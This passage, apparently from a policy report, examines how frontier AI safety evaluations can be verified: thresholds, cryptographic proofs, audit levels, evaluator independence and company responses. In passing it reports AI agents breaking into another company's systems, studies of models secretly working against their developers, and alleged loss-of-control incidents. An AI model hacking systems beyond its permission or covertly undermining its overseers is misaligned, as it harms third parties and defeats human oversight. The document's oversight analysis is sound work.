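Anthropic also uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 covers the development of new ones. Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 as a CB-1 model that does not reach CB-2.

The CB-1 decision is more of a precaution than a finding. Anthropic applied it because Opus 5.5 is about as capable as earlier models that it had already placed at that level to be safe. Anthropic concedes in its summary for Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold. The similarity between the models' test results was measured, but the decision that such results deserve the stricter safeguards is a judgement.

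For CB-2, Anthropic relied mostly on experts who probed the model for weaknesses. On Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Mythos 5.1, which had also stayed below the threshold. The experts found that Opus 5.5 still struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made errors that a non-specialist would miss. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses prevent the model from replacing scarce human expertise. Even so, Anthropic gave it broader biology safeguards than it gave CB-1 models such as Claude Opus 5, so the level alone didn't determine the safeguards.

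A critic could accept everything the experts observed and still reject the conclusion, because a team with its own specialists might catch the model's errors and benefit from the rest. This objection depends partly on how Anthropic defines CB-2. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, notes that the definition used to focus on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new definition, which Anthropic calls a clarification, requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

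Anthropic's decision on AI research is closer to the invented example. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems that the company's staff had solved, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would reach 85%. The gap is 29 points, so that estimate could be quite wrong without changing the conclusion. Anthropic also considered whether AI had doubled the pace of its progress, and cited testing by METR. Not every such decision has been based on numbers like these. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, objects that Anthropic's verdict on that model's autonomy rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the tests had become too easy for the model.

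### Committing to a decision rule

Advocates of cryptographic verification can reply that much of this interpretation could happen before the test. In the invented example, the developer would record in the public register how it will treat refusals and cheating, how it will allow for chance, and what score permits release, as well as the scoring rule and the ceiling. A program would then turn the 200 marks into "release" or "do not release", and a proof would cover that program too.

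How a developer scores refusals can be enough to decide the outcome. If 10 of the 134 failed items were refusals, the score would be 33% counting them as failures, 34.7% excluding them, and 38% counting them as successes. Only the last is above the ceiling. A developer that hasn't registered how it will score refusals can therefore choose the result after the evaluation.

The developer must also decide how to account for chance. A score of 66 out of 200 is reasonably consistent with true success rates of about 27% to 40% on items of the same kind (95% Wilson interval). The 35% ceiling lies inside this range, so the test can't show whether the model's true rate is above or below it. The table compares three rules for this situation.

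| The developer may release the model if | Highest score that passes | Verdict on 66 |
|---|---|---|
| the score is below 35% | 69 | release |
| the whole interval is below 35% | 56 | do not release |
| any part of the interval is at or below 35% | 83 | release |

A proof can cover the computation for any of the three rules, but choosing among them means deciding how much risk to accept, because they favor different sides when the result is uncertain. The strictest would block a model with a true rate of 33% more than nine times out of ten. For a score of 33% to pass that rule, the test would need about 2,200 items, 11 times as many as it has. The loosest would pass a model that solved 41.5% of the items.

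The interval also accounts only for chance in the selection of items, not for the grader's mistakes, which are the larger problem for AILuminate. The rule could correct for those mistakes using error rates from a regraded sample, and it could require a wider interval to allow for error in those rates. No such formula accounts for a better prompt that nobody tried or a subject that the items leave out.

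Evaluators can also face a situation they didn't expect when they wrote the rule. METR already had a standard rule that counts cheating as failure. Applied mechanically, it gives 11.3 hours, and a proof would have certified that figure. Readers learned more from the evaluators' refusal to rely on the figure than from the figure itself. A good scheme would therefore let evaluators depart from the registered rule, as long as they publish the computed verdict and explain why they disagree. To prevent abuse, it could let them change "release" to "do not release" but not the reverse. A developer that thought a "do not release" verdict was mistaken would have to register a new test.

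Thresholds stated in words are harder to turn into rules a program can apply. OpenAI could replace "many hardened real-world critical systems" with working attacks on, say, three of ten named systems, but a model that broke two of those and several unnamed systems would then pass as safe. Rules can also become outdated. OpenAI retired the tests it had used for the High level in hacking because models had reached the top of the tests' range, so a rule tied to them would no longer distinguish one strong model from another.

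According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's revised safety policy relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. That is defensible when a model saturates the tests, but it leaves less that a cryptographic commitment can fix in advance.

The developer could also register the sentence that the public will read, with one version for each possible outcome. For 66 correct answers under the simplest rule, an accurate version would be "The model solved 66 of 200 items. Its true rate on such items is probably between 27% and 40%, so this test does not rule out a rate above our ceiling of 35%." If the developer registered "safe to release" instead, critics could object to that wording before there was a score.

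## Who must still be trusted, and whether proofs help or mislead

A claim that a developer registers before a test protects the public only if someone independent reads it, challenges any overstatement and can get an answer. Finding good test items and eliciting a model's full capabilities also require independent people. Most advocates of cryptographic verification accept this and offer proofs as one tool among several. Some critics go further and argue that proofs can leave the public worse informed than having no proofs at all.

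### The critics' case

Paris and colleagues argue that because developers are racing one another and responsible development takes time and money, a company may be tempted to exaggerate how well its system performs or how seriously it takes its principles. Outsiders can't easily catch this because companies limit access, citing trade secrets, privacy and security. Cryptographic and statistical methods can verify particular claims despite these limits, but their designers must first replace the question that worries the public with one a computer can settle. Paris and colleagues hold that designers of existing schemes commit systematic fallacies in this step.

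In the invented test, the public wants to know whether the release would help someone do serious harm, but the proof shows only whether one committed file gives 66 passes on another. The test substitutes 200 items for harm, a file of weights for the product, one set of prompts for everything attackers might try, and a score below 35% for safety. A dishonest developer can read the published scheme, see which of these substitutions nobody checks, and cheat there. It can then show a valid certificate, so the public may trust it more than before.

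*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), which deals with AI agents that make things up, points out that a model can correctly compute a confident falsehood, and the result will still pass verification. Espejel's *Proof Validity Is Not Statement Validity* describes a problem closer to the cryptography, which is that a valid proof can carry a false description. A proof is a file, and somebody has to attach details such as which model it concerns and which rule applied. Espejel changed this description in seven ways. A checker that examined only the proof rejected one of the seven altered versions, while a checker that also tied the proof to its full description rejected all seven. This was a small test on his own set-up, but he works for a foundation that promotes a blockchain built on such proofs, so he has little reason to exaggerate their faults.

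*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. It calls for caution because leading experts have warned of human extinction but can't agree on how likely it is or how to make advanced systems safe. A cryptographic proof could make the shift worse, because critics would have to explain to the public what a valid certificate leaves out. However, a rule that blocks release whenever the result is uncertain would keep the burden on the developer.

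*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for a similar mistake in audits, where the auditor examines one part of a company correctly but draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. The paper describes four forms of this error, and all of them can occur with a proof of a test score.

- An auditor may look only at the best-known model. Developers also run internal research models, previews for partners and versions tuned for particular customers, and a proof covers only the model in the commitment.
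- The system may change after the audit. A developer can loosen a filter, add a tool or send some requests to a different model, and a commitment reveals this only if it covers the part that changed.
- Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help to cause harm when other software links many of its steps together.
- A company can guard its public service well and its stored weights badly. A thief who takes the weights escapes every safeguard that the company built around them.

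### Proofs and the claims people make for them

Suppose a well-known developer announces the invented result. On the rough figures used earlier, an outsider gives the whole safety claim a 0.32 chance of holding, and a valid proof with a complete register justifies raising that to 0.34. If a reader takes "cryptographically verified" to cover the whole announcement and raises the estimate to 0.9, only 0.02 of the increase is justified. The other 0.56 comes from the reader's wrong inference, perhaps encouraged by the developer's publicity, even though every statement in the certificate is true.

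On this reading, the objection is an argument against overclaiming. A critic can fairly reply that the people who design a verification scheme should foresee how the public will read it, which gives them a duty to publish what the proof leaves out next to what it covers. The experiments by Luck and colleagues show that a dishonest company can exploit a gap, but they don't measure how readers react. Readers also misjudge scores that carry no certificate, as when people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on one harness with an older model's 7.8% on another. Researchers could measure how much a certificate misleads people by showing them the same announcement with and without one and asking how safe they think the model is.

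The objection is strongest when a developer offers a proof in place of access. An evaluator who wants transcripts, fine-tuning and conversations with staff is a nuisance to the company and might find problems, so a company with a valid certificate could decline by saying that its results are already verified. The proof then does harm even if nobody overstates what it covers, because it displaces better evidence. If the proof replaces only the developer's unsupported word, the public gains something and loses little. Paris and colleagues want the field to draw on more disciplines and to develop rigorous technical and non-technical methods, and they don't ask researchers to abandon verification.

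### AVERI's four levels of assurance

The most detailed plan for the non-technical side comes from AVERI, the nonprofit that tested Gemini in Google's enclave pilot. Its founders and many co-authors from other organisations proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more can't solve the problem, because many details should stay confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Independent auditors would see those details and publish conclusions that others could rely on, as accountants do with company finances. The levels show how much an auditor saw, and so how much weight the conclusion deserves.

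| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems; samples of training and test logs; computing records; interviews with staff in several departments | Problems in systems nobody sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
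| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data; internal messages about safety; the right to examine anything and interview anyone relevant | Fraud that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus logs that reveal tampering, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

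Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI models in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of 2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, well short of the few weeks typical of even AAL-1.

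The scheme uses cryptographic evidence only at AAL-3 and AAL-4, because only those levels account for possible fraud. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. At AAL-3 the auditor receives computing records with cryptographic evidence of where they came from, such as proofs of training, and at AAL-4 the chips themselves attest to what they ran. A very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 result when the stakes are very high, so Brundage and colleagues suggest AAL-4 for checking an agreement between the United States and China.

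Some of these tools could be used earlier. Proving the invented test would cost about $25 in computing time, less than a hundredth of a per cent of the price of the cheapest audit. At AAL-2, auditors are supposed to develop statistical fingerprints of a model to confirm that the company has deployed the one they examined. Commitments and random challenges would confirm this more reliably, at least for the kinds of model that current proof systems can handle. But AAL-4 involves more people than any other level. Besides the chips and the logs, it requires surprise visits to data centres, staff interviews at short notice, rewards for whistleblowers and probably a role for governments. The audit teams must share no dependencies, so that one compromised team can't spoil the others' work.

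Many people on the author list work for organisations that carry out evaluations, some of which would gain from a rule requiring companies to hire auditors. The paper states that being listed does not imply agreement with every claim. The proposal partly addresses the conflict of interest by asking for cooling-off periods between jobs at AI companies and jobs at auditors, and for standard contracts that would stop a company shopping around for a lenient auditor. It also recommends a body to audit the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

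### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

An audit that finds a danger does little good if nobody responds. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about leading models. The team picked out 211 that were based on tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that developers' own safety frameworks would treat as a credible hazard. They then searched public documents for a response from the company or from policymakers.

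Of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) received no specific and proportionate published response from the company. A changed model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access counted only if the company said publicly which finding had prompted it. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% overstates how often companies do nothing. A company may fix a flaw quietly, because announcing the fix would draw attention to the flaw, or it may fix several problems at once without crediting anyone. Casper and colleagues limit their conclusion to what the public evidence supports. But even if companies had privately dealt with half of the 154, 77 of the 179, or 43%, would still have had no response. An undocumented fix also does little to help an outsider decide whether to believe that a model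 is safe.

Proofs would help only a little here. An evaluator could use one to show that a dangerous output really came from the released model, so that the company couldn't deny it. But the problem the study describes is that companies don't respond, and a company can ignore a proved finding as easily as an unproved one. The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up would make companies act more consistently. The public register of test runs could include such findings, with a date by which the company has to respond, so that a missing response would be as visible as a missing score.

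### Who pays the evaluators

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Philanthropists, companies and governments provide the rest of the outside evaluators' funding, and a small group of funders accounts for more of it than would be expected by chance. The study covers only disclosed funding, so it may miss other ties.

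An evaluator can be honest even if the developer pays it, and most accountants are paid by the companies they audit. But an AI evaluator also depends on the developer for access, and usually has no legal right to it. If it publishes a harsh report, the developer may not invite it back. The developer may also control what the evaluator can say, as OpenAI partly could with METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

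Proofs and attestations give some protection to an evaluator paid by the company it audits, and they give the public some protection from that evaluator. Neither the company nor the evaluator can alter the score after the run. But an evaluator that wants to please its client can still choose easy test items or give up early. Brundage and colleagues would therefore require someone other than the audited company to fund the audit at AAL-3.

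*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the tension between the access that evaluators need and the secrets that companies protect. Enclaves ease this tension. They also make it harder for a company to use secrecy as an excuse, since a developer that refuses even an encrypted test would have to give some other reason. But evaluators still need a contract or a law to give them the right to test a model.

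### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records, and their report showed how large the attack was. In early October it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the investigation.

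Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. In posts reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the industry is losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any company secrets. According to KJZZ, Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email, and that she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove that access.

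OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. The *Wall Street Journal*'s original report, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cites people familiar with the matter who said the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A company spokesperson told the newspaper that an investigation had confirmed the mishandling of sensitive information. In a later statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI referred to a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers' public letter describes, but did not say what it was. The company also told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules more than once. METR declined to comment.

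Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have legal reasons for keeping the details private. Mowshowitz, a blogger generally critical of OpenAI, concedes both points, although he reports that most outsiders who discussed the case sided with the researchers. But evaluation suffers whoever is right, because staff who see a colleague lose his job after dealing with an evaluator, without a public explanation, will be more careful about what they tell the next one. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would reduce that fear with almost no downside. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations.

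To find out what had happened inside a company, METR and Redwood needed its records and someone who could explain them, so an enclave could not have replaced Korbak.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay to bring evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits them to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

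Anthropic has so far gone further. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team access like that of an employee. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove a few narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

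METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic's scheme has three tiers, and evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission. According to UA.News, SecureBio is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. That requirement seems at odds with SecureBio's own rule against letting developers hide unfavourable findings. Anthropic compares the scheme with the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The comparison is somewhat generous to the scheme, because a bank can't remove its inspectors, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

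OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

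Altman had promised "employee-like access", and these terms offer less. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. After the October dismissals, that rule could deter the people an evaluator most needs to hear from. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but notes that OpenAI presented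 the programme as meeting the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

No law requires a company to keep any of these promises, but courts and regulators can insist on more. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents showing a loss of control over its systems. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) examines seven AI laws and guidelines, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. It finds that they treat documented risk management, traceable tests and incident reports as evidence about properties such as deception and hidden objectives, which current methods can't establish. A proof that a test was run would make the test traceable, so it could help a company satisfy such a law without anyone learning whether its model is deceptive. Paris and colleagues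 fear this sort of misplaced trust.

### Which audit tasks proofs can take over

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as an independent, systematic and evidence-based evaluation. Proofs can supply part of that evidence, and they work best when the rule under audit is itself a computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives the example of a training method that protects people's privacy by limiting the influence of each record and adding random noise. A developer can prove, step by step, that it did both. An auditor still has to judge whether the noise is enough and, because the proof covers only that training run, confirm that there were no others.

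The same paper describes proofs that a finished model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation they require doesn't depend on how long the training took. Such proofs might catch a developer that hands over a half-trained version for testing, but probably not one that has trained a good model to fail on a single subject. Proofs of fine-tuning are also becoming more practical, because a developer can leave the large model fixed and train only a small add-on. With these proofs, evaluators could eventually fine-tune a committed model and show that nothing else had changed.

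| Audit task | What a proof or attestation can do | Whom readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a score came from the stated run | Replace a rerun by the auditor | Whoever wrote the statement and reviewed the checking program |
| Check that customers get the tested model | Replace a statistical comparison | Whoever decides which changes need a new test |
| Check that a training run followed a stated procedure | Replace a review of that run's logs | Whoever confirms that there were no other runs |
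| Grade written answers | Let the auditor regrade only a sample | The graders |
| Inspect secret items | Prevent anyone from swapping items first | The experts who read them |
| Judge the items, the elicitation and the safety conclusion | Record the choices in advance | Evaluators and their critics |
| Find out how a company made a decision | Nothing | Staff who talk, and managers who let them |

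*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) states that running an audit in an enclave removes the need to trust the auditor's staff and equipment. That is nearly right for the first row of the table, since a dishonest employee could no longer alter the score. But the same employee could still have chosen the items, and an auditor's choice of items probably affects a safety claim more often than an altered score does.

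### Where the trust goes

Using an enclave shifts some of the trust to chip makers, who are assumed not to collude with the cloud company. That assumption is weaker when either has a stake in the result. Nvidia, whose processors sign part of the attestation, sells them to the companies under test and signed the White House accord with those companies. Nothing suggests that Nvidia would falsify an attestation, and a scandal would hurt it far more than pleasing one customer would help. Still, an enclave is less useful to an evaluator who distrusts the whole industry than to one who distrusts a single developer.

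Proofs shift more of the trust to the people who review code, such as those who compare FlashProve's Lean proofs with its actual checking program. A mistake in that program could let a false score through for every test that uses the system, whereas a careless evaluator spoils only its own reports. But the code is public, so readers don't have to rely on any particular reviewer, and one competent person who finds the flaw and publishes it is enough. Evaluations based on confidential records lack this safeguard, because usually nobody else can see the records. Proofs have this advantage only if someone does review the code, which takes rare skills, and nobody is obliged to fund the work.

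The people who write the statement to be proved probably gain the most influence. They decide whether it covers the system prompt, the token limit, how refusals are treated and the model's safeguards, and a reader who sees only that the proof is valid may never look at these choices. A developer writing the statement could leave out anything embarrassing, so an evaluator or a standards body should write it, or at least approve it before the run.

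They could test a draft the way Espejel tested his checkers, by changing the model, the items, the prompt or the ceiling one at a time and seeing whether the checker still accepted the result. If it did, readers would have to take that part of the claim on trust.
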